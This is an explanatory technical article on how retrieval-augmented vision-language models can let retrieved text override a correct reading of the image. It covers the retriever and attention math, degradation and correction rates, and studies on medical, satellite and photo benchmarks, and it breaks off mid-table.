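# Over-reliance on retrieved context in retrieval-augmented vision-language models: why models trust retrieved text over the image

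## What does the model receive when a question comes with an image and retrieved text?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. Given a photograph and a question, it writes an answer using what the image shows and what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called the retriever also searches an outside collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. This added text, called the retrieved context, usually raises average accuracy because no model has learned every building, species or patient record. But it also makes some answers wrong that would have been correct without it. This can happen through over-reliance on retrieved context, in which the retrieved text influences the answer more than it should and overrides a correct reading of the image.

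### A chest X-ray, from retrieval to answer

*RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested medical VLMs on yes-or-no questions like "Is there any pulmonary nodule?" (a small round spot in the lung), asked about a chest X-ray. GPT-4 wrote the questions from radiologists' reports.

Their retriever consists of two neural networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other converts a written report into a list of the same length. Training starts from $N$ X-rays, each with its own report. If $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $r_j$ the embedding of report $j$, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, and training lowers this loss:

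$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot r_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|r_j\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{img} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}}$$

The loss falls as each image's embedding becomes more similar to that of its own report than to those of other reports. A second loss compares each report with the images in the same way, and training minimises the average of the two. Given a new X-ray, the retriever embeds it, ranks the stored reports by similarity and passes the top few, typically three or five, to the model.

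Those reports usually describe other patients, and X-rays that look alike don't reliably show the same disease. To test this, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, used BioMedCLIP, an off-the-shelf medical encoder, to retrieve three reports for each of 100 X-rays from a pool of 400 studies of other patients. Twenty-eight of the X-rays had no labelled disease, but for 24 of them, at least one retrieved report described an abnormality. They attribute this to the embeddings, which track anatomy and imaging conditions more than disease. Base rates probably explain much of this too. Seventy-two of the 100 test X-rays were abnormal, and if the pool had a similar mix, three reports drawn at random would include at least one abnormal report about 98% of the time.

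A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or fragments of words, and each token enters the model as a vector. The image must be converted into vectors too. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many experiments in this field use. It combines a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, and the connecting network turns each patch into a vector the language model accepts. This produces 576 image tokens, and a small nodule may fill only one or two of them.

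The number of image tokens varies by model. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports 256 for InternVL3.5, which merges each 2 × 2 block of tokens into one. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, encodes up to five views of an image separately and so produces up to 2,880 tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

The program then joins the instruction, question, reports and image tokens into a single sequence. The wording of the instruction varies and affects what counts as a mistake. Xia and colleagues ask for an answer based on both the image and the report. Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, supply five reports, give the model the role of a radiologist, and tell it, "When context is provided, refer to it to accurately describe the image." A model that relies on the text after that instruction is, to some extent, following it.

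The model uses the finished sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. For a yes-or-no question, the first token largely determines the answer.

Idoko and colleagues give an example, though their task was to write a whole report rather than answer a question. The reference report for study 51856263 names no disease, and LLaVA-1.5 named none when given only the image. When the prompt also included three reports from similar-looking X-rays, the model added a lung lesion that appears only in those reports. With deliberately mismatched reports, it produced six unsupported findings. But LLaVA-1.5 is not a radiology model, and without retrieval it missed most of the findings in the reference reports (an omission rate of 0.80). It may tend to name no disease whatever the image shows, so its correct first answer is weak evidence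 that it had read the lungs correctly before the retrieved text was added.

### How attention divides among the tokens

Inside the language model, tokens exchange information through attention, the operation on which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer architecture. Learned matrices turn each token $i$ into three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The model compares the query of one token with the keys of the others and takes a weighted average of their values:

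$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k} + M_{ij}\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k} + M_{il}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with the number of entries. The softmax function, also used in the retriever's loss, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The weight $a_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. For each $i$, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

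That last property makes the image and the retrieved text compete for attention. Jung and Wang describe the softmax as zero-sum because any weight given to the reports has to come from other tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt holds 576 image tokens and 24 question tokens, all with equal scores. The image then gets 576/600, or 96%, of the attention. Adding 600 report tokens with the same score cuts its share to 48%, even though the image tokens' scores haven't changed. Restoring the image's share to 96% would require raising every image token's score by about 3.3 (the natural logarithm of 26). Real scores are far from equal, so the image's actual loss has to be measured.

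A model also runs this operation many times. Vaswani's team used eight parallel copies, called heads, in each layer, and stacked the layers. Any single figure for "attention to the image" therefore depends on which heads and layers the researchers chose or averaged.

The remaining term, $M_{ij}$, is the causal mask. It equals 0 when token $j$ is at or before position $i$, and minus infinity when $j$ comes later. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get no weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the resulting grid of weights as a lower triangle, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

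The order of the prompt determines which parts can inform which. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Hurts*, treat image, then question, then retrieved context as the common order. In that order, the model processes the question with access to the image but not the retrieved text, which Zhao and colleagues regard as a bottleneck. Xia and colleagues' template instead puts the question first, then the report, then the image, while Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, put the context first.

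| Prompt order | Earlier parts open to the image tokens | Earlier parts open to the question tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question, context | none | image |
| Question, context, image | question, context | none |
| Context, image, question | context | context, image |

The answer comes last in every case, so its tokens can attend to everything. But the representations they attend to, which earlier layers computed, differ from row to row. A model can therefore perform quite different computations in two experiments that use the same X-ray, question and reports.

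### Three sources and three conflicts

A model can draw its answer from the image, the retrieved text or its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. When a model is given only the image and question, researchers call its answer closed-book. That answer can still come from either the image or parametric knowledge, since the model may have read the image well or guessed from what such images usually show. Any two of the three sources can disagree, so there are three possible kinds of conflict.

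Text in the prompt can conflict with the model's memory, for example by giving a false birth year for an actor whose real one the model knows. Paraselli and colleagues collected 37,970 such pairings, each of a celebrity, building or artwork with a false statement, and kept only those where the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact when nothing contradicted it. In half of their comparison, a picture replaces the subject's name. The conflict is still between text and memory, because a portrait shows who the actor is but doesn't show a birth year that the false statement could contradict.

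Retrieved text can contradict the image, as when an X-ray shows clear lungs but a retrieved report describes a lesion. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of conflict in *MMed-RAG*, using a medical VLM and a set of eye images. They replaced each image with a very noisy one that had a different correct answer, but kept the reports retrieved for the original. Without the reports, the model no longer gave the original image's answer. With them, it gave that answer in 55.08% of such cases, so the answer came from the reports and not the new image. The noise weakens this result somewhat, because following a readable report is less clearly a mistake when the image is badly degraded.

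An image can conflict with what the model learned in training. Suppose a user gives the model an edited photograph of a blue strawberry, with no retrieved text, and asks what colour the strawberry is. If the model answers "red", it has ignored the image, but retrieval did not cause the error.

Conflicts between the image and the model's memory are easily confused with conflicts between the image and retrieved text, because the model's answer may contradict the image in both. A model that answers "red" when a photograph has been edited to show strawberries of another colour might still follow the image over a retrieved report, and an experiment that only edits photographs cannot test this. A model that is given a portrait and rejects a false birth year in the retrieved text may also appear to be relying on the image, but the portrait doesn't show a birth year, so the correct one can only have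 come from memory.

Many experiments test one pair of sources and leave the third uncontrolled. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) notes that several studies which present context as images do not control for what the model learned in training, while studies with counterfactual images test that memory against vision. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) focuses on contradictions between the inputs and argues that research on hallucination (output that the input does not support) had neglected them. Jung and Wang distinguish text that overrides memory, which researchers have studied at length in text-only models, from text that overrides visible evidence.

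Which source the model should trust in these conflicts depends on the question. *Task Matters* (2025) found that, for text-only models, the same passage can help or harm depending on whether the task calls for the context or for the model's own knowledge. A vision-language model should answer the nodule question from the image, and a question about when a monastery was founded from the text, provided the text is about the right monastery.

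### Questions that need a picture and a fact

Much of the evidence on retrieval in VLMs comes from questions like the one about the monastery, where the image is necessary but does not contain the whole answer. Researchers call this task knowledge-based visual question answering.

In *OK-VQA*, Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) collected 14,055 such questions about everyday photographs. They filtered these from 86,700 questions by crowd workers, who were instructed to write questions that require outside knowledge. In one example, the photograph shows a teddy bear and the question is which American president has a connection with the toy. A Wikipedia passage supplies the answer, Theodore Roosevelt. However, most OK-VQA questions need only common sense, as Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Encyclopedic VQA*, and current models already have plenty of it.

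Encyclopedic VQA is designed to be harder. Its questions are about details of particular species and landmarks, but don't name them. For example, only the photograph shows that "Who founded this monastery?" is about the Horezu Monastery. The dataset has 221,000 question-answer pairs, each with up to five photographs, and comes with two million Wikipedia articles. PaLI, a large VLM that had the best results on OK-VQA at the time, scored 13.0%. A prototype that found articles through an image search engine reached 48.8%, and perfect retrieval gave 87.0% on the questions that a single article can answer.

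InfoSeek appeared at about the same time with a similar aim. According to Zhao and colleagues, human-verified annotations link each of its image-question pairs to a Wikipedia section or summary about what the image shows.

Zhao and colleagues ran all three datasets with and without oracle context, which is retrieved text that experimenters have chosen to contain relevant or correct information. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for two of their models:

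| Dataset | Test questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, closed-book | LLaVA-1.5-7B, with context | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, closed-book | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 5,046 | 61.65 | 65.46 | 61.92 | 63.80 |
| Encyclopedic VQA | 3,750 | 17.57 | 53.89 | 25.15 | 82.21 |
| InfoSeek | 4,708 | 8.01 | 44.01 | 19.58 | 45.71 |

The small gain on OK-VQA has at least two plausible causes. The models could already answer most of the questions, and the "oracle" passages are noisy because a passage qualifies if it contains the answer string, even if it is irrelevant to the question. In Encyclopedic VQA, by contrast, the passage is the text the question came from.

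Relying on text is often the correct policy on these tasks. Once an experimenter has supplied the article on the right monastery, the model doesn't have to identify the building, which is the hard visual step, and a reader could often answer from the article alone. Zhao and colleagues show examples in which the model answers correctly after they remove the image.

Another patient's chest report can be accurate in every line without showing whether this patient has a nodule. Jung and Wang give the model five reports, with the patient's own report third and the other four as distractors (passages that do not support the right answer). A model that copied the middle report would therefore score well without using the X-ray.

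## How do error counts reveal over-reliance on retrieved text?

Average accuracy can hide over-reliance. If retrieved text spoils 100 answers and repairs 100 others, the average doesn't move at all. To see both changes, researchers put each question to the model twice, once with only the image and once with the retrieved context added, and sort the questions into four cells:

| | Right with context | Wrong with context |
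|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | kept | degraded |
| Wrong closed-book | corrected | still wrong |

The degradation rate (DR) is the share of correct closed-book answers that become wrong with context. The correction rate (CR) is the share of wrong closed-book answers that become right:

$$DR = \frac{\text{degraded}}{\text{kept} + \text{degraded}}, \qquad CR = \frac{\text{corrected}}{\text{corrected} + \text{still wrong}}$$

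### The break-even rule

These rates have different denominators, so a CR above the DR doesn't mean that retrieval helped. Let $A$ be closed-book accuracy, written as a fraction. With context, the model keeps a share $1 - DR$ of its right answers and gains a share $CR$ of its wrong ones:

$$A_{context} = A(1 - DR) + (1 - A)\,CR$$

This is higher than $A$ only if the gains, $(1-A)\,CR$, exceed the losses, $A \cdot DR$. Rearranged, the condition is

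$$\frac{CR}{DR} > \frac{A}{1 - A}$$

For retrieval to raise accuracy overall, CR only has to exceed DR if the model is right half the time without retrieval, but it has to be more than nine times DR if the model is right 90% of the time. The more accurate model has nine times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct.

Jung and Wang supply a case where retrieval falls short of this. They gave SkySenseGPT, a VLM built for satellite images, pictures from NWPU-RESISC45, a dataset with 45 classes of scene. The model had to name the type of land use, and an answer counted as right if it contained the keywords for the correct class. The context was five Wikipedia paragraphs, one of them about that class. Closed-book accuracy was 68.90%, the DR 24.75% and the CR 44.68%, so

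$$0.6890 \times 0.7525 + 0.3110 \times 0.4468 \approx 0.6574$$

which matches the reported accuracy of 65.74%. The CR is 1.81 times the DR, but break-even is 2.22, and the context cost the model about three points.

The reported percentages fit a test set of 3,900 images, with 665 in the degraded cell and 542 in the corrected cell. If context had no net effect, the two cells would be about equal. Under McNemar's test for paired results, the gap of 123 is about 3.5 standard deviations, so the loss is probably not due to the choice of test images.

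The satellite test was one of three. In another, the models saw photographs of people from FACET, a dataset that labels each person's profession and gender. They read a Wikipedia introduction to the profession and wrote a short story about the person, and Jung and Wang checked whether the pronouns matched the labelled gender. The last was the chest X-ray test described earlier. All figures except the ratios are percentages:

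| Dataset | Model | Closed-book | With context | CR | DR | CR/DR | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | SkySenseGPT-7B | 68.90 | 65.74 | 44.68 | 24.75 | 1.81 | 2.22 |
| Satellite | EarthDial | 93.13 | 91.28 | 60.82 | 6.47 | 9.40 | 13.56 |
| FACET | Qwen2.5-VL (7B or 3B; the paper gives both) | 84.91 | 84.34 | 26.62 | 5.41 | 4.92 | 5.63 |
| FACET | DeepSeek-VL-7B | 90.24 | 90.89 | 31.05 | 2.64 | 11.76 | 9.25 |
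| Chest X-ray | MedGemma-4B | 63.76 | 66.33 | 28.00 | 13.56 | 2.06 | see below |
| Chest X-ray | CheXagent-8B | 65.51 | 64.56 | 15.88 | 10.36 | 1.53 | see below |

Context lowered the average in four of the six pairs. CR/DR, which Jung and Wang report as a standalone score, can't rank models that start from different accuracies. EarthDial lost almost two points with a ratio of 9.40, while MedGemma gained more than two with a ratio of 2.06.

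The formula fails on the X-rays. For MedGemma it predicts 65.26%, and the reported figure is 66.33%. The reason is that "accuracy" here is an average of partial scores. A separate program extracts the clinical findings from the model's report and from the real one, and the score is their F1, which combines the share of the model's findings that are correct with the share of the real findings it caught. An X-ray can score 0.6, and context can then move it either way. If $S_B$ is the closed-book score and $S_R$ the score with context, the exact definitions are

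$$CR = \frac{\sum \max(0,\, S_R - S_B)}{\#\{S_B < 1\}}, \qquad DR = \frac{\sum \max(0,\, S_B - S_R)}{\#\{S_B > 0\}}$$

where # counts X-rays. One that scores 0.6 appears in both denominators, so these no longer add up to the whole test set. If $p$ is the share of X-rays that score above 0 and $q$ the share that score below 1, the average changes by $q \cdot CR - p \cdot DR$, and break-even becomes $p/q$. MedGemma's published results fit a $p$ of about 0.70 and a $q$ of about 0.43, which puts break-even near 1.6. By that rule too, context helped MedGemma.

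### How large the benefit can be

The same arithmetic strongly favours retrieval on questions that need an encyclopedia. Zhao and colleagues found that context raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on Encyclopedic VQA from 17.57% to 53.89%. Break-even there is only 0.21 because the model answered so few questions correctly without context, so a CR of a quarter of the DR would have been enough for a net gain. Even if context had made every correct closed-book answer wrong, the loss could not have exceeded 17.57 points. Across the four models and three datasets they tested, context raised the average score in all twelve combinations, by between 1.88 and 57.06 points, though some answers went from right to wrong on each dataset.

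Those gains depend on good passages. On InfoSeek, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 8.01% closed-book and 43.31% with one oracle passage. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the oracle with a real retriever based on CLIP, a general-purpose image and text encoder, the model scored 24.21% with the top passage and 9.86% with the top five, less than two points above its closed-book score.

### Earlier measures and their denominators

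Researchers were counting degraded answers in 2024. In *RULE*, Xia and colleagues defined an over-reliance ratio, which is the share of all wrong answers with retrieval that had been right without it:

$$\text{over-reliance ratio} = \frac{\text{degraded}}{\text{degraded} + \text{still wrong}}$$

They measured the ratio on LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical version of LLaVA, before training the model on such degraded answers. The questions were all yes-or-no. The IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR datasets contain chest X-rays, and Harvard-FairVLMed contains images of the retina. The last two columns below are not in the paper but are calculated from the other figures, assuming the ratio and the accuracies come from the same run.

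| Dataset | Test questions | Closed-book (%) | With reports (%) | Over-reliance ratio (%) | Implied DR (%) | Implied CR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 2,573 | 75.47 | 77.15 | 47.42 | 14.4 | 51.0 |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 4,285 | 63.03 | 66.21 | 47.44 | 25.4 | 52.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 3,470 | 75.79 | 67.35 | 58.69 | 25.3 | 44.3 |

The implied rates are rough estimates. In the separate pool of 6,271 retinal questions that supplied training examples, 36% of all answers went from right to wrong, compared with an implied 16% in the test set.

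Xia and colleagues take the ratio to mean that over-reliance causes about half of all errors, but it can rise even when retrieval spoils no more answers. Suppose retrieved context turns 100 correct answers wrong and leaves another 100 wrong, for a ratio of 50%. If better reports then correct 50 of the answers in the second group, the ratio rises to 67%, even though the model makes fewer errors.

Guessing would also produce an over-reliance ratio of about half. A model might know the answers to some yes-or-no questions and guess at random on the rest, guessing again whenever the prompt changes. Half of its wrong answers with the reports would then have been right without them, giving an over-reliance ratio of 50% even though the reports had no influence on any answer. Its CR would also be 50%. On IU-Xray, a closed-book accuracy of 75.47% would mean that 24.53% of all answers were lucky guesses,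 and losing half of them gives a DR of 16%. The implied rates for IU-Xray are close to this, with a CR of 51.0% and a DR of 14.4%. Only MIMIC-CXR shows clearly more damage than guessing predicts (a DR of 25.3% against 16%), and it is also the only dataset where average accuracy fell.

Real models can fall somewhere between knowing and guessing, and genuine over-reliance could produce the same numbers. But chance probably played some part. When Xia and colleagues switched LLaVA-Med to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, closed-book accuracy on the retinal images rose from 63.03% to 78.32%. This suggests that the original answers involved random sampling. If so, some would have changed on a second run even without reports.

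In *MMed-RAG*, Xia and colleagues added a copy-reference rate, the 55.08% from the noisy-image test described earlier, which they ran on Harvard-FairVLMed before any preference training. The rate covers questions the model answers correctly with the original image but incorrectly with a noisy substitute. It is the share of these that the model gets right again when it also receives the original image's reports. This is more direct evidence of copying, since the reports are the only remaining source of information about the original image. But on yes-or-no questions any change of answer counts as a copy, so the coin-tossing model would score 50%. A control with unrelated reports would show how much of the 55.08% is due to the reports' content.

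The paper also reports a figure of 43.31% for over-reliance but defines it in two incompatible ways. One passage describes it as the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, which would make it a DR. A later passage describes it as a share of errors, as in *RULE*. The later definition is more plausible. Given *RULE*'s accuracies for the same model and dataset, a DR of 43.31% would mean that retrieval corrected 82% of the originally wrong answers. If the figure is a share of errors, the DR would be about 23%, close to the 25.4% in the table.

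### Was the damaging text accurate?

Wrong text can mislead a model, and some researchers claim that accurate text can too. Jung and Wang write that even "perfectly accurate" oracle context can make a model abandon a correct answer. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in how the model processes its input, not in the quality of retrieval. Neither set of experiments isolates accurate text well enough to establish that it misleads models.

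In the satellite test, one paragraph describes the right class of scene and four describe other classes. These distractors are hard to dismiss because Jung and Wang chose them with RemoteCLIP, an encoder for satellite images that matches pictures with text. Each paragraph may be accurate about its own subject, but the prompt doesn't indicate which one applies, so the model has to use the image to choose. This could explain both of SkySenseGPT's high rates, since having five candidates instead of 45 makes it easier to correct a wrong answer, but the four plausible distractors can also lead the model to abandon a right one.

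If SkySenseGPT did copy a distractor, that would still be over-reliance, though on a passage about the wrong scene. The model was prompted to treat the image as "primary evidence" and the text as support, so the error can't be blamed on the instruction as it might be in the X-ray test. One could check for copying by counting how many of the 665 degraded answers name a class from one of the four distractors. Some may have other causes, such as a correct description that lacks the required keyword. Empty or garbled responses make up only 0.36% of all outputs, so they account for few of the 665.

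The X-ray prompts have the same weakness, with four of the five reports belonging to other patients.

FACET has no distractors, but its articles don't contain the answer. Jung and Wang chose gender-neutral introductions to each profession, so a model that switches from "she" to "he" can't have copied the pronoun. It may have relied on a stereotype learned in training, which would mean the text weakened the influence of the image without supplying an answer. Mistakes are also hard to interpret because the prompt asks for a "short fictional workday narrative" and describes the photograph as synthetic, and a writer of fiction could reasonably change the character's gender.

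Zhao and colleagues come closer to testing accurate text, though they state that their oracle passages are not strictly ground truth. The passages are weakest for OK-VQA, the dataset they use to illustrate the problem, because of the answer-string rule mentioned earlier. For a bowling question whose answer is "strike", a passage about a labour dispute could qualify. For InfoSeek, they join three passages. Encyclopedic VQA offers the best test because its questions come from the passages themselves. Some of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers still went from right to wrong there, which is the strongest evidence in either paper that accurate text can do harm. That evidence comes only from the roughly 659 of 3,750 questions that the model initially answered correctly. A passage that contains the right answer can also contain other names and dates that the model might pick instead.

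### Separating copying, distraction and chance

To find out why an answer changed, an experimenter could run the same questions under several conditions:

| Text added to the prompt | What a change from right to wrong would indicate |
|---|---|
| None; ask the same question again | Chance |
| Unrelated text of the same length | Distraction by added text of any kind |
| One passage that gives the right answer | Harm from accurate text |
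| One passage that gives a known wrong answer | Copying, if the model repeats that answer |

Asking the same questions again matters whenever the model samples its answers at random. Suppose the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $s_i$ on each run. Across two independent runs, the expected number of answers that change from right to wrong is $\sum s_i(1-s_i)$, and the expected number that change from wrong to right is the same. Chance therefore produces a CR/DR equal to $A/(1-A)$, the break-even value. For example, suppose a model always gets 60% of questions right, always gets 20% wrong and is right half the time on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy is 70%, and between two identical runs its DR would be about 7% and its CR about 17%.

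Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured this noise on text-only questions. They asked each question 20 times alone and 20 times after long strings of meaningless made-up words. They estimated how much change sampling alone would produce by repeatedly drawing simulated "with context" results from the runs without context, then subtracted that estimate from the change they observed. Mistral-Large-3's average accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell by only 3.0 points, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 11.3 points, counting rises and falls alike. A minority of questions can account for most of that average. On the worst-affected tenth, accuracy fell by 53.2 points. Even after allowing for chance, meaningless text can evidently make some answers worse and correct others.

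Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a repeat run should give the same answers, and the added text must have caused the changes they saw. This doesn't show whether the text's content mattered. Jung and Wang report standard deviations across repeated evaluations, but for the satellite images these are almost exactly the size expected from the limited number of images (0.74 points for SkySenseGPT's closed-book accuracy). These deviations probably don't measure how often the model changes its answer to the same prompt.

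Unrelated text changes VLMs' answers. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on four benchmarks, adding random Wikipedia passages to yes-or-no questions about images. Between 2.3% and 20.5% of all answers changed, depending on the model and benchmark. When they introduced the same text as a caption "possibly related to the image", the share rose from 4.3% to 42.0% for Qwen2-VL-7B on one benchmark. A control with unrelated text therefore needs the same introductory wording as the real documents.

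The changes were not random. Wang and colleagues measured each answer's margin $m$, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and found that a straight line predicts the margin with context from the margin without it:

$$m_{context} \approx a\,m_{closed} + b$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in the image, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05. A closed-book margin of 1.5, a "yes" with about 82% confidence, becomes roughly −0.2, a "no". Any "yes" with a closed-book margin below about 1.9 would switch to "no". The unrelated text makes the model less certain and pushes it towards "no", so hesitant correct answers are most at risk. An answer that gets worse when the text is added may therefore show that the model was unsure of its reading of the image, even when the text contained nothing to copy.

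The articles in FACET don't give the answer either. Context changed the correctness of about 8.6% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers and 5.4% of DeepSeek-VL's, counting both degraded and corrected answers. Both figures are within the range that Wang and colleagues found for unrelated text. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but the articles' subject matter may have little to do with the FACET result.

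The unrelated text should be as long as the real documents, because length alone could affect the results. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested this on text-only models by masking the extra tokens so that the model could not attend to them, and accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. But masking itself appears to reduce accuracy, so ordinary visible text is the safer control. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that accuracy on a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler was 0.96 to 0.99 when the filler was visible and 0.48 to 0.54 when it was masked.

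With those baselines in place, giving SkySenseGPT only the paragraph about the correct class for each satellite image would test the disputed claim directly. If its DR stayed near 25%, the accurate text would be causing the harm. If its DR fell to the level for unrelated text, most of the harm would come from the four distractors. Giving the model only one distractor would then measure how often it copies the text. There are 45 possible classes, so a model that switches to the exact class in the passage is unlikely to have done so by chance, as it easily could on a yes-or-no question.

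The number to report is the difference in error rates between conditions. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures this difference for a text-only system when its operators replace one retriever with another. Where one new retriever missed a relevant passage that the old one had found, 16.8% of answers went from right to wrong, compared with 6.3% in a control sample of the same size. Losing the passage therefore accounts for at most the 10.5-point difference.

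## Do models always side with the text?

Models don't always follow retrieved text when it conflicts with the image, though the text can turn a correct answer wrong. Researchers measure a model's modality preference, or how often it follows text over an image and vice versa, by giving it one source in each form that support different answers. Different teams have found that most models follow text over a photograph, that some accept a passage more readily when it is presented as an image than as text, and that models shown a picture often ignore the text and answer from memory.

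### A false sentence about a photograph

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, paired each of 5,500 questions about images with a matching text, a corrupted text and an irrelevant text. One image shows a pizza, and the question is which green vegetable is on it. The matching text correctly mentions green pepper slices, the corrupted text mentions broccoli florets, and the irrelevant text is a Wikipedia passage about a politician's schooling. The images include everyday photographs from the VQAv2 dataset, scanned documents, maths problems with figures, and screenshots of web pages. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

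Each model answered from the image alone, from the text alone and from both together. Deng and colleagues kept only the questions on which the image-only and text-only answers differed. Let $p_{img}$ be the share of these on which the combined answer matched the image-only answer, and $p_{txt}$ the share on which it matched the text-only answer. The text preference ratio is then

$$TPR = \frac{p_{txt}}{p_{txt} + p_{img}}$$

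At 50% the model has no preference. A high ratio is desirable when the text is true and harmful when it is false. These are the results for the 1,000 VQAv2 questions, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy, false text added | TPR, true text | TPR, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88 | 68.17 | 49.86 | 9.58 |
| GPT-4o | 78.39 | 70.75 | 69.03 | 27.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51 | 50.79 | 13.17 | 29.22 |
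| GPT-4o mini | 69.82 | 51.55 | 89.15 | 52.42 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.33 | 49.29 | 88.32 | 59.40 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 82.96 | 42.87 | 79.10 | 67.56 |
| Phi-3.5 | 75.65 | 35.23 | 79.51 | 74.05 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.02 | 37.61 | 86.45 | 74.43 |
| Claude Haiku | 51.02 | 26.33 | 86.74 | 82.71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45 | 28.69 | 86.25 | 85.52 |

Of the ten models, all from 2024, seven followed the false text more often than the image, and three favoured the image. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed true and false text about equally often, and false text cut its accuracy to 36% of the closed-book figure. Its degradation rate was at least roughly 64% (the bound is approximate because VQAv2 gives partial credit). Claude Sonnet lost no accuracy. Deng and colleagues call the overall pattern "blind faith in text", which describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B much better than Claude Sonnet.

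Increasing model size helped a little. On photographs, the ratio for false text fell from 86% for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT to 68% for the 34-billion-parameter version, but on scanned documents it fell only from 88% to 83%.

The ratio can also be misleading. Qwen2-VL-7B apparently followed false text only 29% of the time, yet it lost 35 points of accuracy. The formula leaves out answers that match neither source, and these may make up a quarter or more of Qwen's answers. With true text, the ratio was only 13%, even though accuracy rose from 85.51% to 92.76%, so the text must have corrected about half of the model's errors. Differences in wording probably explain part of the low ratio, because Deng and colleagues compared answers by exact match, which would treat "pepper" and "green pepper" as a disagreement.

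Most models followed true text more often than false text, but that doesn't show that they can detect false text. True text conflicts with a model's reading of the image mainly where the model misread the image, and it may have been unsure there anyway, whereas false text also conflicts with readings the model is confident in. Deng and colleagues found that models tended to follow the text when they were confident in their text-only answer but not in their image-only answer, and to follow the image in the reverse case. A model that relied only on confidence in this way would still follow true text more often.

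In the screenshot task, the model had to name the brand behind a web page from a screenshot and the page's HTML. Deng and colleagues inserted a made-up brand name into the HTML. They told the model that the screenshot was the primary information and warned it of adversarial text. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet lost no accuracy, while Molmo-7B-D lost 46 points. Phi-3.5's accuracy fell from 84.40% to 60.68% with the false name, and to 16.44% when random Wikipedia sentences replaced the HTML. The false name probably did less harm because the altered HTML still contained the page's genuine text, including clues to the real brand.

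None of these texts came from a retriever. To approximate retrieval more closely, Deng and colleagues used BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. It found passages that resembled the question but had nothing to do with the image. Text preference rose with the passage's relevance, and Molmo-7B-D's ratio passed 10% with the top-ranked passage. But random passages had already produced 9.36% in the main test, so relevance may have added little. The high ratios in the table come from sentences that describe this particular pizza and answer the question outright, which an encyclopedia article or another patient's report wouldn't do.

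Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference for text comes from training on far more text than images. The preference has persisted beyond the models of 2024. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 11 VLMs persuasive messages that contradicted clear visual evidence, and average performance fell by more than 48.2% after one round. Retrieved documents, however, are usually not written to persuade.

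### The same passage as text and as an image

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim gave 13 models passages that contradicted their parametric knowledge. Each passage came either as ordinary text or as an image of the same words in black on a white background, so any difference in the answers had to come from the format.

To find out what a model remembered, they asked each question five times with no passage and kept it only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied the contradicting passage and asked three more times. The external-source following rate (EFR) is the share of questions on which all three answers matched the passage. If $x_I$ is the prompt with the passage as an image and $x_T$ the prompt with it as text, the normalised image-over-text gap is

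$$G = \frac{EFR(x_I) - EFR(x_T)}{EFR(x_I) + EFR(x_T)} \times 100$$

$G$ is 100 if the model follows the passage only when it is shown as an image, and −100 if the model follows it only when it is given as text. The table shows five of the models on ConflictQA, whose contradicting passages were written by language models. The paper reports $G$ and the difference between the two rates, and the rates themselves can be calculated from these.

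| Model | Followed as text (%) | Followed as image (%) | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 53 | 42.86 |
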